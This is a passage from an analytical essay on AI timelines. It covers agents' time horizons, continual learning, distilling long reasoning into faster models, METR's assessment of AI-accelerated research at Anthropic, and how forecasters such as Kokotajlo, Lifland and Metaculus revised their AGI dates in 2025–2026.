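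Measuring both kinds of work by how long each task takes a person avoids part of this problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed real research tasks without human help in March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table show time horizons calculated from these estimates with METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its time range.

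| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 55 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubles about every five months, a little slower than the four months on METR's tasks. The horizon is also much shorter than on METR's tasks, where the best models often complete work that takes people 12 to 24 hours. At 80% success, the horizon hardly grows, because success in October fell less steeply with task length. The 80% figures are far less certain because they apply to tasks much shorter than any in the data.

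In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the 80% level to argue that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind forecasts based on benchmarks. How quickly the gap is widening therefore depends on how reliable an agent has to be. The 80% level matters more to an employer who wants to stop checking the work. But researchers may also give better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would make progress look slower than it is.

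TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Software is usually easier to test than a message is to judge, so the agents' success didn't depend only on how easy the work was to check. The communication tasks may have been easier to do, or judged by a lower standard.

### Learning on the job

People get better at messy work by doing it. An office worker learns which colleague to ask, what a client really wants and which rules nobody follows. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each new task with the same abilities, plus whatever notes it receives. In 2025 a series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spread the view that AI couldn't do significant jobs without a major advance. One proposed advance was continual learning, the ability to keep learning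 from experience after training. If AI does need continual learning to do these jobs, more training on checkable problems won't be enough, and the date of transformative AI depends on when somebody solves a separate research problem.

Wiblin replies that agents became useful without continual learning. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to do substantial projects alone. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning in that time. He attributes the change to more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, which made mistakes at each step rare enough for agents to complete long tasks.

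That is good evidence against the view that agents would be useless without continual learning. It is weaker evidence against the claim that agents need continual learning to replace an employee, because those programmers were delegating well-specified tasks that don't take months of experience with one organisation.

Epoch AI tested learning from experience more directly with a benchmark based on the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Agents played repeatedly and kept notes on what they had learned. They tried few of the 32 broad types of card deck, and newer models showed no clear tendency to try more. The agents struggled even when given a detailed strategy guide. If poor memory were the only problem, the guide should have largely solved it, so the agents apparently also have trouble acting on advice.

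METR's time horizons mostly leave out the advantage of experience, because the people METR times are new to the code they work on. Wiblin thinks someone who knows the code well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon shrinks to 1.6 hours, and getting back to 16 would take 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent rate. Without continual learning, AI might therefore match experienced programmers about a year later than METR's trend suggests. The delay would be longer in jobs where experience matters more, especially if much of what an employee needs to know isn't written down.

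## Can reasoning models speed up the making of their successors?

AI research is one of the few office jobs in which programs can check much of the work. They can test new code and measure whether a new training method raises a small model's score. So even if skills learned on checkable problems are little help in running a café, they should be useful for building the next model. Reasoning models can write training data for the next model and do part of the researchers' work. Better models would therefore help produce still better ones, and this is the main way the shift to reasoning could bring forecast dates much closer.

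### Learning from longer thinking

In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord described how a developer could turn long reasoning into a lasting improvement. A model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to reach the same answers faster. When the new model reasons at length, it gets further than the old one did, and its answers become the training material for the next model.

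DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. It started with a network that looked at a position and, without looking ahead, gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. To play better, the program searched through possible continuations before each move, running the network thousands of times. Two copies played 25,000 games like this. DeepMind's training procedure then adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network helped the search find better moves, and the cycle repeated.

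After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games, with each round taking about 50 minutes. Ord gives the final strengths as Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

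| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the final network played about as well as a human professional. But search added more than 2,000 Elo points, and the network alone would have won only about one game in 50 against AlphaGo Lee. So even in the best case known, repeated distillation moved only part of the benefit of long thinking into quick answers.

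For language models, Ord imagines starting with GPT-4o, letting it reason at length as o1 does, and training the next model to give o1's final answers without the intermediate reasoning. He says it isn't at all clear that this would work. The gains might level off early, each new model might need more parameters than the last, or the rounds might take too long.

The process is also easier in Go than in most language tasks. Like the Hex programs that Jones trained, AlphaGo Zero could practise without limit and got an exact result after every game. Language models rarely have both advantages. AlphaGo Zero also always played against a copy of itself, which kept each game at about the right difficulty. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, revising them several times and keeping only those that seem original and free of detectable errors. A model would presumably do the judging, and any errors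 it missed would go into its successor's training data.

Whether the gains last matters more than how large they are at first. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude in pretraining, or about five times as much compute. Suppose that in each round the model uses ten times as much inference, and that distillation keeps half of the gain, or 0.35 orders of magnitude. Six rounds then add 2.1 orders of magnitude, slightly more than a GPT generation, without making answers any longer. If the gain instead halves with each round, the total never exceeds 0.7 orders of magnitude.

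Companies have taken at least some of these steps. DeepSeek partly trained V3 on the outputs of an early version of R1, then built the released R1 on V3. But models designed for quick answers have improved more slowly on Epoch AI's index than the best reasoning models, though some of them may also be smaller. If the process worked as well as it did in Go, the quick-answer models should be improving very fast.

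The same method can produce text for pretraining, which may be its more immediate use. A developer can have a reasoning model write proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and add them to the data for the next base model. The model can also grade existing human text so the developer can drop the worst of it. According to Ord, this would mainly let pretraining keep growing despite the shortage of good text.

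### Two uses for the same compute

Ord's essay argues that extra inference has nearly opposite effects depending on where a company uses it. If the company uses it in deployment, and each user's question takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. The first AI that does a job as well as a person may then be too expensive for wide use, which would give researchers time to study it before it changed the economy much.

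If the company uses inference during training, it pays for that inference once. It can then run many copies of the improved model cheaply from the first day and use the model to start the next round. Ord therefore thinks using inference this way could shorten the time to transformative AI.

Companies have a financial reason to move the cost of thinking into training. Ord approximates a model's lifetime compute as

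C ≈ N × D + C(post-training) + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens per answer. With 10 trillion training tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, answering questions takes more compute than pretraining did once users have asked 10 billion of them. With answers of 100,000 tokens, it takes only 100 million questions. A popular model passes that point easily, so training it to give shorter answers soon pays for itself.

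A company could also go through several rounds of training without releasing a model, and Ord warned that outsiders might not know whether timelines were getting shorter.

### What the companies report

Reasoning models can also speed up progress by doing research. Most figures on this come from AI companies themselves. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

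Anthropic also grades its research tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. By then AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI.

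OpenAI estimates that its agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but this figure is also self-reported. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

None of these figures gives the speed of research directly. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, since researchers also read, plan and wait for results, and they write less valuable code when code becomes cheap. In a July note, METR (2026) put this into a formula:

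U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how much more a researcher achieves with AI, β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If σ is close to 1, researchers divide their time as before, g is 8, and the formula becomes U = 8^β. Assuming the extra code is of normal quality, researchers who used to spend 30% of their time coding then achieve about 1.9 times as much, and those who spent half achieve 2.8 times as much. Changing σ to 0.5 or 2 hardly affects these results.

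People's estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate the help they get from AI.

Experiments would be more convincing, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more software developers were refusing to take part in its latest experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who took part probably benefited less from AI than those who refused, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how long each task had taken.

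### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in his commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including a list of what METR had access to: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

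METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but called this number very uncertain. METR thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

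Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80%, because Anthropic also removed the argument for AI's large share. METR was at least able to disclose that its conclusions depended on hidden evidence.

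METR also lists ways it could be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how useful new models were in practice.

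### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic had published more modest findings shortly before. In its August risk report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic had become less confident of this because the models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. In September, it attributed the jump at Claude Mythos Preview to a one-time event and said progress had since continued at the old rate.

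These estimates answer different questions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Research with AI and the same research without it | less than 2× |
| Anthropic, September, with Mythos 5.1 | Released models and the earlier trend line | one jump, then the old slope |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Recent and earlier growth on its index | 1.7× |
| METR, November | The same, with newer unreleased models | 1.9× |

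METR's two central estimates are compatible with Anthropic's August statement. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than double. METR still judged that the August report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

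The September finding is harder to reconcile with METR's. A single jump raises average growth over a year even if the trend before and after it is unchanged. For example, if an index normally gains 14 points a year and jumps by 6 once, it gains 20 that year, or 1.4 times the usual amount. To reach 1.9 times, it would have to gain almost 27, so the 6-point jump would explain only about half of the extra growth. The difference comes from the unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that one jump followed by a return to the old rate fits the public models but not the unreleased ones. He also reports that Anthropic changed its own estimate to at least 1.5× later in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

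Three models is a small sample, and all three come from Anthropic. The best public models across all companies showed no such acceleration on Epoch AI's index up to September 2026. Anthropic may have sped up while other companies didn't, or the unreleased models may be the first sign of a change that will appear in public scores later.

The dispute has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

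### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra points out that doubling the pace of overall progress requires far more than a doubling of researchers' speed. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra growth in effective compute, and they must improve

2 + (growth of compute ÷ growth of algorithms)

times as fast as before, with both growth rates taken from the earlier period. If the two used to contribute equally, this gives 3. If algorithms contributed twice as much, it gives 2.5.

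Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. To improve algorithms two to three times as fast with no additional compute for experiments, the researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she guesses that the speed-up in their work must by now be about tenfold. She is very uncertain but notes that this is close to the staff's own estimate of 12.

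The agreement is weak evidence because METR gave the staff's answers so little weight. The figures on code suggest a smaller speedup. If an eightfold increase in code makes researchers 1.9 to 2.8 times as productive, the same assumptions imply that algorithms improve 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast and that overall progress is 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. The code figure predates the newest internal models, which may explain part of the difference, and something besides researchers' speed may explain the rest.

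### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes that the missing factor is compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, which is a different quantity. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much faster, they would have more ideas than they could test, and the company would have good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

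software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

A company that increased only its labour would need 7.4 times as much to triple software progress. If R&D compute grows in step with labour, tripling both is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. If METR's 80% covered the gain from both, AI labour's own share would be about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

His argument rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the company's actual R&D compute isn't public. One could reply that AI caused the extra spending, since nobody would have bought the chips without ideas to test on them. But a forecast depends on how the acceleration continues. A company can run more AI researchers by making its software more efficient, but more experiments need more chips, which are in limited supply. For a while, it can also get chips for experiments by taking them away from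 paying customers.

Chips limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes four days of writing code and analysing data, and six days of running experiments. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 days instead of ten. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take six days. Researchers could use the saved time to start more projects, but those projects would compete for the same chips, as would the agents that write the code.

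METR looked for such limits and found no evidence that a lack of experimental compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it received more information, and it says it isn't confident in the result.

### Does the loop keep itself going?

Cotra's argument implies that progress can continue at twice the old rate only if AI gives researchers more and more help, because discoveries get harder while the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. Progress slows down again if the models improve too slowly to provide that help, and the acceleration compounds if they improve faster than needed. Cotra's most naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year.

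Under Greenblatt's weights, the outcome depends on how much more work each doubling of software efficiency needs than the last. If AI does all the research labour and the number of chips stays fixed, a doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the next doubling then needs 30% more work than the last, it arrives in 11% less time, and each later doubling comes sooner still. If it needs 80% more work, it takes 23% longer, and progress keeps slowing unless the company adds chips.

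Which of the two outcomes happens therefore depends on how quickly the problems get harder, and the public evidence doesn't settle that. METR found a faster pace over one year, which is compatible with both outcomes because the effect of harder problems would take time to appear. Better software could also make AI researchers more capable, not just more numerous, which would strengthen the loop. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such loop takes hold when they forecast delays.

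For now, people are still essential to making new models. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that there are some signs fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

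Much of what people still contribute is probably judgement about which experiments to run. This judgement is harder to train than coding, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks and many chips. Better judgement would also do more than any other skill to reduce how much limited compute slows research. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a model that raised the rate to one in 10 by choosing better experiments would produce as many improvements as doubling the chips available for experiments.

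## How have forecasters changed their dates since the first reasoning models?

Forecasters moved their dates earlier after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Individual changes were often two years or more, but they partly cancelled out. When o1 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project expected AGI in 2027. By April 2026, he expected it in about mid-2029. Over the same period, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his date from 2035 to about mid-2033.

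### The winter of o3

The harder of Metaculus' two AGI questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), includes assembling a model car among its tasks. A copy of the page from 22 December 2024, two days after the o3 announcement, shows a median of 1 January 2032. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, reports that the median dropped by about a year, to mid-2031, when o3 launched. On Manifold, a prediction market, the date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2029.

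The post gives little weight to either change. The Metaculus forecast had fluctuated between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so mid-2031 was only the early end of its usual range. The post suggests that forecasters may already have allowed for longer reasoning, because chains of thought were not a new idea. It concludes that AGI might be a year closer.

The heads of the AI companies sounded much more excited. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was confident the company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said two to three. Many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would improve everything else too, because earlier training to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well. In a comment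 on the January post, the writer Gwern suggested another reason for the mood at OpenAI: its staff could watch each model produce training data for the next.

The Metaculus median may have fallen further that winter. One copy of the harder question, stored on 22 February 2025, gives a median of 4 April 2030. But Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, stored on the same day, lists the harder question at 31 July 2032. At least one of these figures must already have been out of date. The April 2030 figure was recorded after the December one, since the number of forecasters had grown from 1,437 to 1,499. The July 2032 figure has no forecaster count, so it could date from before o3.

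### Second thoughts in 2025

According to Wiblin, the Metaculus median moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026, which is two years and four months later. If the median really was April 2030 at some point in between, it then moved later by more than three and a half years. Even so, November 2033 is at the late end of the median's range before o1.

The hundreds of forecasters gave no joint explanation, so the reasons come from Wiblin's reading of the mood in the industry. Two of them concerned reasoning models directly. Getting better at mathematics hadn't enabled the models to book a flight or organise an event, and the gains seemed to depend on longer thinking and on reasoning training, neither of which companies could afford to scale up by the same factor again. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that the weak transfer from mathematics to other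 tasks had lengthened his own timeline. Broad transfer had been one plausible route to very fast progress, and he now thought the evidence had basically ruled it out.

The other reasons for later dates were older worries that more people began to take seriously. AI looked impressive in demonstrations but had changed few workplaces, it didn't learn on the job, and automating coding might not speed up AI research much. Wiblin wasn't confident that any of this justified the change, since AI companies had always found something else to scale up.

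Nearly everyone moved their dates later. FutureSearch, which tracks public AGI forecasts, found that Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford did so between 2025 and 2026. Of the people it followed, only Benjamin Todd, who had written a case for AGI by 2030, moved his date earlier during 2025.

A small change in a forecaster's probabilities can move the median date by several years. Wiblin describes 2028 to 2032 as a make-or-break period, because the industry can't keep expanding its use of chips, electricity and staff at recent rates for much longer. A forecaster who agrees will put a lot of probability before 2033 and spread the rest thinly over later decades. Suppose she gives AGI a 48% chance by the end of 2032 and two more percentage points for each year after that. Her median is the end of 2033. If disappointing news lowers the 48% to 40%, her median moves four years, to the end of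 2037.

### What moved Kokotajlo and Lifland

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI going back to 2018, usually with an explanation. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came before reasoning models existed. His median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022. It was still 2027 in January 2025, a month after o3. In February, when enthusiasm about reasoning models was high, he moved to 2028. He said his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that the slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions.

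He moved his date to the end of 2029 in August 2025, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, which his group had published in April, AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. In January 2026 his median was December 2030.

Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024. He thinks the last step, from 2038 to 2035, came at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, he moved to 2032. He gives two reasons for this change, neither of which is o3. An early version of his group's forecasting model had produced earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems had scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Reasoning models may have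 contributed to those scores, so o1 could have influenced him indirectly.

He brought his forecast forward to 2031 in April 2025. In July he pushed it back to 2033 because of corrections to the model and evidence of "downlift" (AI tools slowing programmers down). In November he moved it to 2035, the same year he had forecast before o1, because of early results from a new model.

The group published that new model at the end of December 2025. AI Futures Project reported that it put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A significant part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The old model had also ignored that improvements get harder to find, and Wiblin says that including this added one to two years. Both changes came from the modellers revising their view of how research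 works, not from a new result from reasoning models.

Lifland's forecast changed less than the model's. In April 2025 the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and forecast 2030. By the end of that year he expected an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, in early 2032.

Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. According to Lifland and colleagues, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the year the group had once considered most likely with a date from the new model that was closer to a median. The two can differ widely within a single forecast. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next six years 10% has 2027 as her most likely year and the end of 2030 as her median. The articles also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's settings.

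### Coding agents bring the dates back

At the end of 2025, programmers found that they could leave substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5, and expectations changed again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

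Most of the reasons concerned the measured speed of progress in coding. METR had revised its tasks, which made the trend steeper, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months of progress at his new and old doubling times. So between a third and a half of his 18-month change may have come from lowering the requirement, and the rest from faster progress.

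They also gave some weight to evidence other than benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers they respect at AI companies also kept predicting automated research even sooner than the forecasters did.

Reinforcement learning probably caused much of the improvement in coding agents, so reasoning models contributed to this update. But forecasters changed their dates because the agents worked and the trend continued, and hardly anyone cited a new discovery about reasoning training. Every forecaster tracked by FutureSearch who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

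Greenblatt's changes are harder to date. He seems to have moved his forecast later in his August 2025 post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, since Kokotajlo said he agreed with the post's direction when he moved his own median to the end of 2029. A 2026 post is titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Kokotajlo cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI makes research labour 1.7 times as productive, so by that estimate the condition in the title hadn't been met.

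Some forecasters change their dates only because they have thought more about them. In the discussion of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one participant first placed their dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, they decided they were close to Lifland on both milestones, and said they had mostly just thought about it more carefully. A change of a few months in one person's median may therefore mean very little.

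Wiblin brought his forecast forward by about a year between January and July 2026. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it began to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he called 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. He moved his date because useful agents had arrived about a year before he expected them, AI companies' revenue had grown very rapidly, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. The jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the evidence that longer thinking cost less than he had feared also favored an earlier date, while the poor results on messy work favored a later one. METR's trend didn't affect his date, because the horizon had grown as fast as he expected. He still sees a very real chance that the transition takes until the mid-2030s.

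The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Wiblin quotes, wrote in March 2026 that events were around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2021, which apparently means that AI had advanced faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures he had imagined. He thought that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends and that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI coming soon, which is a weaker claim than having evidence that it will.

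### The second half of 2026

In August the AI Futures Project changed its method again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. They no longer rely on the time horizon alone, because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another based on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They give most weight to coding uplift.

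In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and *T* is the doubling time, then

time remaining = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *T* at five months. That means 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028, very close to his median in April. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, *u*, which is hard to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. An uplift of 1.04, the low end of the results from a METR experiment, would delay it to spring 2030. Kokotajlo regards that figure as roughly a lower bound.

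All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the methods aren't fully independent, since the same people chose the inputs for each, and those people acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the combined model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

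The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Until then, the group had left this unclear, and its members had assumed different things. A deliberate slowdown can only delay a milestone, so forecasts that rule one out should have earlier dates than forecasts that allow for it. The clarified assumption could therefore explain part of any small shift since April. AI Futures Project had published no further update by 24 November.

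The Metaculus forecasters were slower to return to earlier dates. The median for the harder question was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki made in mid-March 2026, and October 2032 in a July copy of Metaculus's question list. Another copy of the list, from either July or October, gives 8 November 2030. The question had 670 comments in that copy, up from 650 in March. These dates are most consistent with the median staying near autumn 2032 until the summer and falling by about two years by October.

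If the November 2030 figure is right, the median has moved only 14 months earlier since December 2024, but the range around it has narrowed much more. In 2024 the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2027 to April 2043, almost 16 years. In the later copy it runs from March 2028 to October 2036, less than nine years. The early end moved eight months later, while the late end moved more than six years earlier. Forecasters had come to think AGI was less likely to arrive within a year or two, and much less likely to take until the 2040s. *Broad timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, is about the width of the range.

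The table lists the main revisions, with the date of each forecast in brackets.

| Forecaster | Target | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (January 2026) | None; Wiblin suggests weak transfer and high costs |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 (January 2025) | 2028 (February 2025) | Gaps between benchmarks and real work |
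| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 (April 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) | Events slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Faster horizon growth, lower requirement |
| Lifland | AGI | 2035 (mid-2024) | 2032 (December 2024) | Early version of his model, RE-Bench scores |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) | Corrected model, downlift, then a new model |
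| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 (December 2025) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | Faster horizon growth |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research looks plausible | 2029–2030 (January 2026) | 2028 (July 2026) | Agents, revenue, faster research, cheaper reasoning |

### The panel that expects 2050

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. That assumption makes the date look earlier than it otherwise would. The experts' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so the two answers together imply only about half that, a 40% chance, by 2050.

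The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus instead requires AI to pass a few specific tests, although one of them involves robotics. The two dates are about 20 years apart if we use the November 2030 figure.

Lifland's forecasts give a rough idea of how much a stricter definition matters. He defines AGI as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as the institute's definition. He expected it in about mid-2033, still some 17 years before the panel's median. He thinks going from an Automated Coder to AGI takes about three years. If a stricter definition adds about as much time to the panel's forecasts, it explains only a small part of the 20-year gap.

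The difference in definitions could explain more for people who expect slower progress. An expert might think that AI will outdo professionals in most office jobs by 2035 but in the last few only by 2050, so a definition that says "every" would lead her to give the later date. Measuring this effect properly would require asking the same people about both definitions.

Much of the remaining gap probably reflects different views of what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people with long timelines may expect the same benchmark scores as everyone else but think those scores reveal less about real work. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025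 benchmark results about as well as those with longer timelines.

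## What evidence would tell the competing views apart?

Most of the forecasters who moved their dates in 2025 and 2026 were looking at the same charts. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training in the same organisations often draw very different conclusions from the same data. This is partly because a rising score fits several explanations. These explanations lead to different dates, and evidence can separate them only where they predict different results.

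### Four views

On the pretraining view, the pace of progress still depends on base models. Reasoning training brings out what a base model has already learned, so large gains come when a company finishes a bigger or better pretraining run, and gains between runs are small.

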